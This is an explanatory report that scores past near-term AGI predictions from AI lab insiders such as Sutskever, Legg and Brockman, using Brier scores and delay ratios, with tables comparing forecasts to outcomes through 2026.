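# How well have informal near-term AGI predictions from lab insiders held up?

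## What counts as an insider prediction, and how to score one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Since about 2015, people at the companies trying to build it have predicted when it would arrive. They have done so in emails, talks, interviews and staff votes, and in private conversations that others later repeated. Many of the predicted dates were only a few years away, and enough have now passed to assess how well the predictions held up.

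Most of the intermediate advances that insiders predicted did happen, though usually late. The predicted AGI dates that have passed either were wrong or can't be judged because the speaker never said what would count as AGI. A fuller answer depends on what kind of statement each person made and what they meant by AGI.

An insider is someone who works at or leads a laboratory building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) when making the prediction. People who have left are former insiders, who may be well informed but no longer see the newest unreleased models. A relayed prediction reaches the public only through somebody else, who may alter it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts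 to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found many reasons to distrust the article, which gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He could not establish what Minsky believed in 1970.

### Three kinds of statement

Some insiders give both a date and a probability, which is the most useful form for scoring. Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put a 50% chance on "minimal AGI" by 2028 in the company's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Once the deadline passes, a scorer can compare the 50% with the outcome and combine the result with those of Legg's other forecasts. The deadline is still ambiguous, since "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

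More often the speaker gives a date and leaves out the odds. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A scorer can see that he was wrong by 1967 and work out how late the event came, but can't tell whether he was 55% or 95% sure, and the second would be a much larger error. Treating a bare date as a certainty is probably too harsh. Treating it as "more likely than not" is more lenient, but still a guess.

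Other claims are vague. In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told a conference that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility", as Synced (2018) reported, but he gave no odds or deadline.

American intelligence analysts had trouble with the same phrase in March 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him soon afterwards what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

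A later survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found that the problem was widespread. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a number within ten points of the most common answer. Only 49% of the analysts did so for "serious possibility". For "better than even chance", 78% of them chose a number within ten points of 60%. Respondents also disagreed about "next few years": 19% took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five.

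In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. That wording includes both odds and a deadline, which shows that people at the laboratory could be specific when a commitment depended on it.

A scorer can conclude from Sutskever's remark that he took near-term AGI more seriously than many researchers did in 2018, but can't judge his accuracy without knowing what probability and time frame he meant. If he meant a 20% chance, the absence of AGI several years later is unsurprising, but if he meant 80%, it looks like a bad miss. He could also answer that the near term is not over.

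### What would have to happen

A predicted date is only as clear as the event it refers to. Three definitions matter most for the predictions of the past decade. OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter. The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact wording. Minimal AGI is Legg's term for the lowest level he would call AGI.

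| | OpenAI Charter | HLMI | Minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | an artificial agent able to manage, at a minimum, "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" |
| How much it must do | Most valuable work | Every task, except where being human is itself an advantage | Everything cognitive that is typical of people |
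| Standard | Better than humans | Better than human workers | As good as a typical person |
| Physical work | Not specified | Included, on a literal reading | Excluded |
| Cost | Not specified | Must be cheaper than people | Not specified |

Legg also described how he would test for minimal AGI. Examiners would assemble a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know typical human performance. A system that failed any of them would fail the test. If it passed them all, a team with full access to its internals would get a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team found even one, the system would fail.

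A system could work alone for weeks and, with robots attached, outperform people at jobs that make up 70% of all wages, yet still be unable to tell reliably which of two cars in a photograph is bigger when one is further away (a weakness Legg mentioned in 2025). It would meet the Charter definition, but it would fail Legg's test because of the cars, and it would fail HLMI because there are still tasks it can't do. A second system could do every cognitive task about as well as the median adult, never better, and cost more to run than a person's salary. Legg would call it minimal AGI. It would not meet the Charter definition, because the median adult does not outperform accountants at accounting or nurses at nursing, and it would be far from HLMI. If either system arrived by 2027, whether an insider who said "AGI by 2027" was right would depend on which definition they meant.

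Small changes in wording can shift forecasts a lot. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This should mean nearly the same as doing every *task*, but the forecasts for occupations were about 70 years later. The researchers were not certain why.

The same label can also cover different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists HLMI under an older definition that requires only the ability to do most professions at the level of a typical human. OpenAI has elsewhere described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of economic value.

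Legg's threshold for AGI has varied. On the podcast, one failure was enough to disqualify a system. In a social media post he wrote of "virtually all cognitive tasks", and the critic Gary Marcus replied in *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg had redefined the term in a way that "dramatically moves the goal posts". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, requires median human level on "most" cognitive tasks. The core idea looks fairly steady, since Legg also spoke in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast of the cognitive things people can typically do. But AI systems have such uneven abilities that one could reach human level on most tasks years before it does so on every task. Genewein and colleagues say that current models are already superhuman in many respects and still not general enough.

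One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests of human cognition to score AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. This helps with future forecasts, but no one can convert an old remark about "AGI" into a score on a scale that didn't exist at the time.

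Legg has said that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. Sarma and colleagues add that some forecasters mean the first system in a laboratory, others its wide use, and others its economic effects. They also caution that definitions don't explain every disagreement, since people in the same organisation with the same data often still disagree about timing.

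### Scoring a forecast that has odds

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. If the event does not happen, the first scores 0.5² = 0.25 and the second scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If it does happen, the first still scores 0.25, but the second scores 0.95² = 0.9025.

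Under this rule, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 50% would raise that to 0.25, and stating 5% would raise it to about 0.27.

One miss is weak evidence that the forecaster who said 50% had poor judgment, even though the sceptic's score in the example is a hundred times lower. If the true chance was 50%, the event would fail to happen half the time; if it was 5%, it would fail to happen 95% of the time. The miss is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 times as probable on the sceptic's view, so a reader who began undecided between the two should now favour the sceptic by about two to one.

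A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Over many predictions, about half of the events they give a 50% chance should occur, so some misses are expected. Five misses in a row at 50% would be more worrying, because a calibrated forecaster would miss five independent predictions only about 3% of the time. But if five colleagues each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the same year, they are all predicting the same event, so their five misses provide little more evidence than one.

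Average scores can also mislead, because a forecaster can score well while giving almost no warning of the one event that matters. Suppose someone says each year for ten years that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in the next twelve months, and it arrives in the tenth year. Their average Brier score is about 0.10, far better than the 0.25 of someone who said 50% every year.

### Late predictions and open ones

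A prediction that gives a date but no probability can't receive a Brier score, but a scorer can still measure how late the event was. The delay ratio is the time the event took divided by the time predicted for it. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after he spoke, so his delay ratio was 4.

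Recent forecasts have come closer. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put first-year progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a delay ratio of about 1.5. If that pace held, a development predicted to take three years would take a little over four and a half. The group graded its own work, and one year is a short test.

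The delay ratio can be calculated only for events that have happened, so an average leaves out the slowest ones. If an event hasn't happened by its predicted date, a scorer can still give a minimum ratio. For example, a prediction made in December 2020 for December 2024 and still unfulfilled in December 2026 has a delay ratio of at least 1.5, and that minimum rises every month until the event happens.

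A forecast is open if its deadline has not passed and its event has not happened, as with Legg's 50% for 2028. Counting his forecast as a miss would penalise him for choosing a distant date, and counting it as a hit because progress looks fast would assume the event will happen by the deadline. Scoring a batch of forecasts early also produces too high a share of hits, because a forecast that something will happen can come true at any time but cannot fail until its deadline.

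The score for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, depends heavily on the scoring rule. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists eight of the essay's major predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Aschenbrenner gets three out of four if "on track" counts as a hit, but zero out of one if only settled predictions count.

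### Which predictions survive

All of these methods assume a fair sample, but no one has a full list of insider predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that past predictions about AGI were largely informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. A private remark becomes known only if someone repeats it or a document containing it becomes public. Bold predictions are repeated more often than dull ones, so journalists had little reason to quote an engineer who expected AGI in 2060.

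By comparison, the annual *State of AI Report* ends with about ten predictions and grades them in the next edition. For 2018 to 2025 it counts 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% accuracy counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. These forecasts look one year ahead and are much easier than predicting AGI, but the total is known. Without a list, the same record would look 87% accurate if readers remembered every hit and only five misses, or 30% accurate if they remembered every miss and only ten hits.

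Predictions also lose their context when people repeat them from memory. Writers on AI often quote Simon's claim from 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon also said people would keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving and face-to-face service. So it is unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like AGI.

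Muehlhauser found a further problem in an older collection of AI forecasts. About 70% of the entries came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Predictions from the labs are similarly concentrated, because a few founders and chief scientists speak often and some repeat the same date for years. Thirty quotations from six of these people are closer to six independent opinions than thirty, and perhaps fewer than six, because they talk to one another so much.

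## 2015 to 2018: the forecasts in OpenAI's early emails and talks

OpenAI's founders made some unusually checkable forecasts in their early emails to one another and to Elon Musk, the laboratory's co-chair and an early funder. They often gave both a specific event and a deadline. The emails became public through Musk's legal fight with the company. OpenAI (2024) released some that December to argue that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, and others came out as court evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts both sets in date order.

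Nobody seems to have picked these emails for the quality of their predictions, so they are probably a fairer sample than remarks that journalists chose to quote. They still aren't a random sample, because OpenAI wanted to show that it had needed billions of dollars and so had reason to favour emails that link AGI to expensive hardware.

### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to Sutskever that the probability of DeepMind, a rival lab owned by Google, "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% in two to three years, but might not pass 50%.

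If Musk meant a 10% to 50% chance that DeepMind would have AGI by early 2019, his Brier score is between 0.01 (for 10%) and 0.25 (for 50%). He may instead have meant that by 2019 DeepMind's chance of *eventually* succeeding would look higher than 10%, which no event could confirm or refute. He also wrote that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so he may have inflated his estimate.

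Sutskever's reply the same morning was more cautious. The field still lacked key ideas, he wrote, and was doing "pretty badly with language". Researchers didn't yet know how to make a system learn without labelled examples, carry skills from one task to another, or keep learning over a lifetime. Computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He thought large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than top people. He gave no date for human-level AI, but he expected OpenAI to achieve "a conventionally significant result" within six to nine months, without saying what would qualify.

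His emphasis had changed by 12 June 2017, when he told Musk in an update that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) on one experiment, so they could run an experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle in similar time.

A month later, on 12 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, a longer argument for expecting AGI soon. He wrote that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. He also claimed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He attributed this to human psychology, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if training takes less time. He argued that the largest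 model people can train in about a week therefore limits what they can discover, and that faster hardware raises this limit.

He then predicted that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for the next four to five years, because companies were building highly parallel chips that suit neural networks. That would compound to a speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in simulations where AI agents compete.

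Added together, the two periods end between July 2023 and July 2025. Because he used the words "as little as", this range is the early end of what he expected, not necessarily his best guess.

The step from hardware to algorithms is the weakest in the argument. Sutskever acknowledged that several key ideas were missing, such as how to build a curious system or one that could act as a scientist. He thought history showed that researchers would find them once they had enough computing power, much as physicists would quickly work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. But a discovery can require fast computers and still take a long time. A history of breakthroughs also leaves out the problems that more hardware didn't solve.

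The hardware forecast was wrong too, at least for individual chips. By Nvidia's specifications, the speed of its leading training chip rose from about 125 trillion operations a second in 2017 to about 990 trillion in 2022, an eightfold increase in five years. Sutskever may have been extending a different trend, the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman told two congressional subcommittees in 2018 that this computing power had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. That is almost elevenfold growth a year, but part of it came from using more chips at once.

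### What Sutskever expected by 2020, and by 2025

Sutskever gave no probabilities for the forecasts in his July email, but said that most of these things "should" happen within three years. The delay ratios below use 12 July 2017 as the start date.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.8 |
| No system passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Correct | None |
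| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | First top score at a major world final in September 2025; repeated wins by August 2026 | 2.7 for the first, 3.0 for "consistently" |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Unit distance conjecture disproved, May 2026 | 3.0 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Has not happened | At least 3.1 |
| Hardware ten times faster every year | July 2021 to July 2022 | Wrong for individual chips | None |
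| Enough computing power for a chance of AGI overnight | July 2021 at the earliest | Can't be judged without the algorithm | None |
| The right algorithm, and so AGI | July 2023 to July 2025 at the earliest | Has not happened | At least 1.2, from the later date |
| AGI for less than $10 billion in hardware | No deadline | Unresolved | None |

**Chatbots.** Sutskever didn't define "convincing", so dating the first convincing chatbot to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is a judgement call. A scorer who accepts an earlier, less capable chatbot would get a lower ratio. In December 2018, Sam Altman, another co-founder, told Musk that he hoped for "a good dialogue bot" the following year, so OpenAI didn't think it had one yet. If ChatGPT was the first good one, it took almost four times as long as Altman had allowed.

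OpenAI also reached ChatGPT by a different route from the one Sutskever expected, though he was roughly right about the product. In his June 2017 update, he described self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with one another, as a key path to AGI. On the same day, researchers at Google posted the paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT mainly by having a network predict text and then refining it with human feedback.

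The 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) took place in Baku on 4 September. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems within the five-hour limit, enough for first place had it been a human team. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's Gemini solved ten, which would have put it second among the university teams.

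One top score doesn't show that AI wins "consistently", and humans still won elsewhere that year. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo have an algorithmic division, for problems with exact solutions, and a heuristic one, where programmers compete for the best result on an open-ended task. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic division, and the company's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithmic one. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, later took first place against 804 people in a shorter AtCoder contest.

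AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) advertised a bonus of 600,000 yen for a human who beat OpenAI's system and came first, but nobody did. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI won both divisions in July. Its system solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists could solve.

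The next month, a system from another company, Nvidia, did as well when tested during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students. It had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the winning human score as 498.27. Two companies had now won three different contests, so the summer of 2026 is a reasonable date for "consistently".

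The date for theorems depends on which problems count. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of open questions, and The Decoder reported that people and AI systems, separately or together, solved about 50 of them in early 2026. Several of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. Counting one of those would lower the delay ratio to about 2.8.

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is a better test. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports.

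There are good reasons to count it. The problem was 80 years old and mathematicians cared about it. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, calling the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

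The model *disproved* a conjecture, which still fits Sutskever's phrase "unproven theorem" because a disproof is also a theorem, and he probably meant any famous open problem. A stricter scorer could require a proof that some conjecture is true, but a proof at any later date in 2026 would also give a ratio of about 3.

Computers had done this before Sutskever wrote. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, by searching through logical deductions using rules that people had written. That proof doesn't fulfil Sutskever's prediction, because he was forecasting what neural networks would do.

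The robotics prediction is the clearest miss among the three-year forecasts. Even a generous reading of "completely solved" would require robots to do most of the physical work that people do in unfamiliar homes and workplaces, and in December 2026 they still can't.

**AGI and its cost.** AGI had not arrived by July 2025. GPT-5, released the following month, got only a little over halfway up Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Sutskever didn't define AGI in the email, and OpenAI didn't publish its definition until 2018. A draft of the Charter that Altman sent Musk that April referred to "most economically-valuable creative work"; the published version dropped "creative". But the forecast was wrong under any common definition. Sutskever could argue that he was giving the earliest plausible dates.

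The estimate of less than $10 billion in hardware can't be checked until somebody builds AGI, but it looks low. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres, although those would also serve paying customers.

In this email Sutskever was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. He wanted to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million in equipment and another $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He also wanted exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He planned to grow the staff from 55 to 120 by January 2019, which proved fairly accurate, though he and his colleagues largely controlled hiring. According to a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI's new for-profit arm, which employed most of its people, had a staff of around 100.

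### Forecasts of weeks and months

A desire for funding can't easily explain all of Sutskever's optimism, because he was just as bold about projects whose results Musk would see within weeks. The table includes a later forecast by Altman about the same robot hand.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Solve one-on-one Dota 2 | 12 July 2017 | Beat top professionals by 11 August 2017 | 2.0 |
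| 20 July 2017 | Beat all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 | 20 August 2017 | Beat top professionals by 11 August, but other players found ways to win | 0.7, on a lenient reading |
| 12 June 2017 | Robot hand does at least one of three tricks | 12 December 2017 | Solved a Rubik's Cube, 15 October 2019 | 4.7 |
| 20 July 2017 | Physical robot hand solves the cube | September 2017 | As above | 11 |
| 17 December 2018 | Robot hand demonstrations, including the cube | March 2019 | As above, for the cube | 2.9 |
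| 12 July 2017 | Adversarial examples "completely" solved | 31 August 2017 | Has not happened | At least 68 |

Dota 2 is a video game usually played by two teams of five, but it can also be played one-on-one. When Sutskever promised to solve the one-on-one version in a month, OpenAI's program had only just beaten a weak amateur. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the program first beat a semi-professional, narrowly, on 8 July, four days before the deadline. Between 7 and 11 August it beat a series of leading professionals, including Sumail, the top one-on-one player, who lost all six games. The program did achieve what Sutskever had forecast, and quickly, but it took two months instead of one.

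On 20 July he also told Musk that the bot was "no longer exploitable", which was wrong. At a tournament in August, players tried to beat it by any means possible over more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to lead a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. The bot had beaten the professionals within the month, as he predicted, but it could not beat "all humans".

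The robot hand took much longer. In June 2017 Sutskever expected it to do at least one of three things within six months: solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen, or rotate a pair of balls in its palm. By 20 July a simulated hand could solve the cube, and he told Musk that the physical one would do so in September. In December 2018 Altman was still planning to show all three tricks in early 2019, so evidently none had been ready in 2017.

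On 15 October 2019, OpenAI published *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, which reported that its robot hand could solve the cube. The hand still succeeded only 60% of the time, and 20% from the hardest starting positions. A standard algorithm chose which faces to turn, and neural networks handled perception and movement.

According to Irpan (2019), OpenAI needed two months to solve the cube in simulation, another year to get a real hand to manipulate a solid wooden block, and fourteen more months to solve the cube with a real hand. A simulator can't reproduce the friction and elasticity of real objects exactly, so a network that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot. OpenAI eventually got around this by varying the simulated conditions more and more widely during training, until the network could adapt to the real hand. In July 2017 the simulation was working and Sutskever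 seems to have treated the job as nearly done, but more than 90% of the time it would take still lay ahead.

The least accurate forecast was about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an AI system misreads them. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever wrote that a defence was starting to work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem by the end of August. Eight days later he reported that OpenAI had released an adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle.

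As of December 2026, nobody has a complete defence. A complete defence has to stop every attack, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, so early success against known attacks is weak evidence that a solution is close. In December 2018, more than a year after the deadline, Altman was still hoping for an image classifier that never made a mistake a human wouldn't, which would require solving much the same problem.

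### What they said in 2018

On 31 January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". The deadline would be January 2028, but the statement is hardly a forecast. Brockman was reporting on fundraising conversations, and someone who believes AGI *can* happen within ten years might give it only a 10% chance.

Brockman was more definite about safety. He believed that OpenAI was on course to solve it, "at least in broad strokes", in the next three years. No one had done so by January 2021, and methods for making AI systems behave as intended are still unreliable, so the delay ratio is at least 2.9.

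That April, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, wrote to him after talking to Altman. She said that the Dota bot's rapid improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her message gave no dates or number of people worried, and the view had passed from the staff to Altman to Zilis before it reached Musk.

In public, OpenAI's leaders said less about timing. In his testimony to Congress, Brockman used the Charter's definition of AGI and gave starting companies, making business deals and writing books as examples of what such a system could do. He said that AGI might come sooner than people commonly believed. He also said that OpenAI didn't know whether the expected growth in computing power would be enough or whether AGI would need some future breakthrough, and that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in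 either direction".

That may have been good advice, but nobody can score it, because his testimony was consistent with AGI arriving in 2021 or in 2060. His only claim with a time frame was that computing power could increase substantially each year for at least five more years. This held up, as developers were training far larger models in 2023 than in 2018.

Brockman also spoke at an AI conference in San Francisco that September. The abstract of Brockman (2018), *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, cites the same growth in computing power as a reason to plan for AGI, but gives no date or probability.

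Sutskever's talk in November, in which he called near-term AGI a serious possibility, has the same problem. He gave no range of years that the audience could later check, although he had given Musk one in private sixteen months earlier. Synced reported the evidence he did give: the error rate on ImageNet had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016, machine translation had improved, and AI systems had beaten professionals at Go and Dota 2.

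Musk made the most pessimistic forecast in the emails. On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, he put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. This forecast can't be scored either, because OpenAI's resources did change dramatically. By March 2019 it had created a for-profit arm and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. An unconditional 0% would have earned the worst possible Brier score of 1, since OpenAI became a leading rival to Google.

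## 2019 to 2022: OpenAI's staff vote and Shane Legg's long-held date

OpenAI's early emails record what a few founders expected. The best-known evidence about the rest of the staff comes from the journalist Karen Hao's (2020) article *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, which reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the lab thought it likely within 15 years. *MIT Technology Review* published it in February 2020, so the 15 years end in early 2035, or a few months sooner if the vote took place in 2019.

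On the simplest reading, the median answer was about 2035, roughly ten years later than the dates Sutskever had given Musk in 2017. The real gap may be smaller, because Sutskever was describing the earliest dates he thought plausible and the staff were presumably giving best guesses. Still, his dates were a poor guide to what OpenAI's staff as a whole expected.

OpenAI has not published the question, the number of voters or their answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff had the Charter's definition of AGI in mind. Hao wrote that the estimates "differ widely" and that people mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, so some of them may not have thought hard about it. The reported figure would be the same whether the other half of the lab expected AGI in 2040 or in 2100. The voters also weren't a neutral sample, since people who doubt that AGI is possible seldom join a company founded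 to build it. TNW (2020) highlighted Hao's report that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the Charter, which may have discouraged doubters further.

In *Conjecture internal survey*, Sala published detailed results from a staff poll at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Sala asked colleagues for a range of years as well as a best guess. Of the 23 people who took part, 18 answered the question about AGI, and most of them chose 2030 or 2035. Their best guesses ran from 2027 to 2035, but the latest years in their ranges ran from 2029 to 2300. Sala warns that the forecasting site Metaculus was showing 2031 at the time and probably influenced the answers. OpenAI's staff may likewise have copied a number from one another or from elsewhere.

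The OpenAI vote can't be scored yet, and it will be hard to score even in 2035. If the median answer was 2035, about half the voters will have been wrong about whether AGI would arrive before or after that date, no matter when it arrives.

### Legg's forecast from 1999 to 2026

Legg's forecast is much better documented. In December 2009 he was a researcher at University College London and had not yet co-founded DeepMind, so he wasn't yet an insider. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. He then replaced the single year with a range, and he has restated the forecast many times since.

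| When | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, as he recalled in 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, written interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011, blog | Human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
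| December 2025, Google DeepMind podcast | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026, as Digg reported | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Treated as a single date, the 1999 prediction was wrong, because 2025 passed without AGI. The later versions are still unresolved. The 65% forecast for "before 2028" will have a Brier score of 0.12 if it comes true and 0.42 if it doesn't.

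Computing power was one of two reasons Legg gave in 2009 for his dates. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. He concluded that hardware was unlikely to limit AGI any longer and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test, in May 2022, which gives a delay ratio of 1.1 to 1.2.

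His other reason was neuroscience. He thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and that researchers already understood much of how it learns from reward. The hard part was the cortex, which handles perception, language and planning. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

Powerful generative models did arrive at about that time, but they use the transformer rather than the techniques Legg had listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, goes further, writing in his lecture slides *Human Level AI by 2030?* that biological brains have had almost no influence on the best AI systems. If he is right, Legg's timing has held up better than one of his two arguments for it.

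Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected to the narrow range in the comments on the 2009 post. He argued that other people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before putting 90% on an 18-year window. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who strongly disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". He may have accepted some of the criticism, because in the 2011 interview he put only 90% on AGI arriving by 2050.

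At the end of 2011, Legg also expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came out in May 2022. Counting Gato gives a delay ratio of 1.3, but it couldn't process sound, so a strict scorer would wait for a later system.

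### Whether the target moved

In 2009 Legg didn't define "roughly human level". When an interviewer used a similar phrase in 2011, Legg called it vague, because a machine would surely be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

By the 2025 podcast *The arrival of AGI*, where he set out his test for minimal AGI, Legg was distinguishing that level, which matches a typical person, from full AGI, which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder reported that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in about 2031 to 2034.

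If Legg had a typical person's ability in mind in 2009, neither his target nor his date has changed much. If he meant the full range of human ability, his date is now several years later. The word "roughly" fits the typical person better, but he had no reason to choose between the two at the time.

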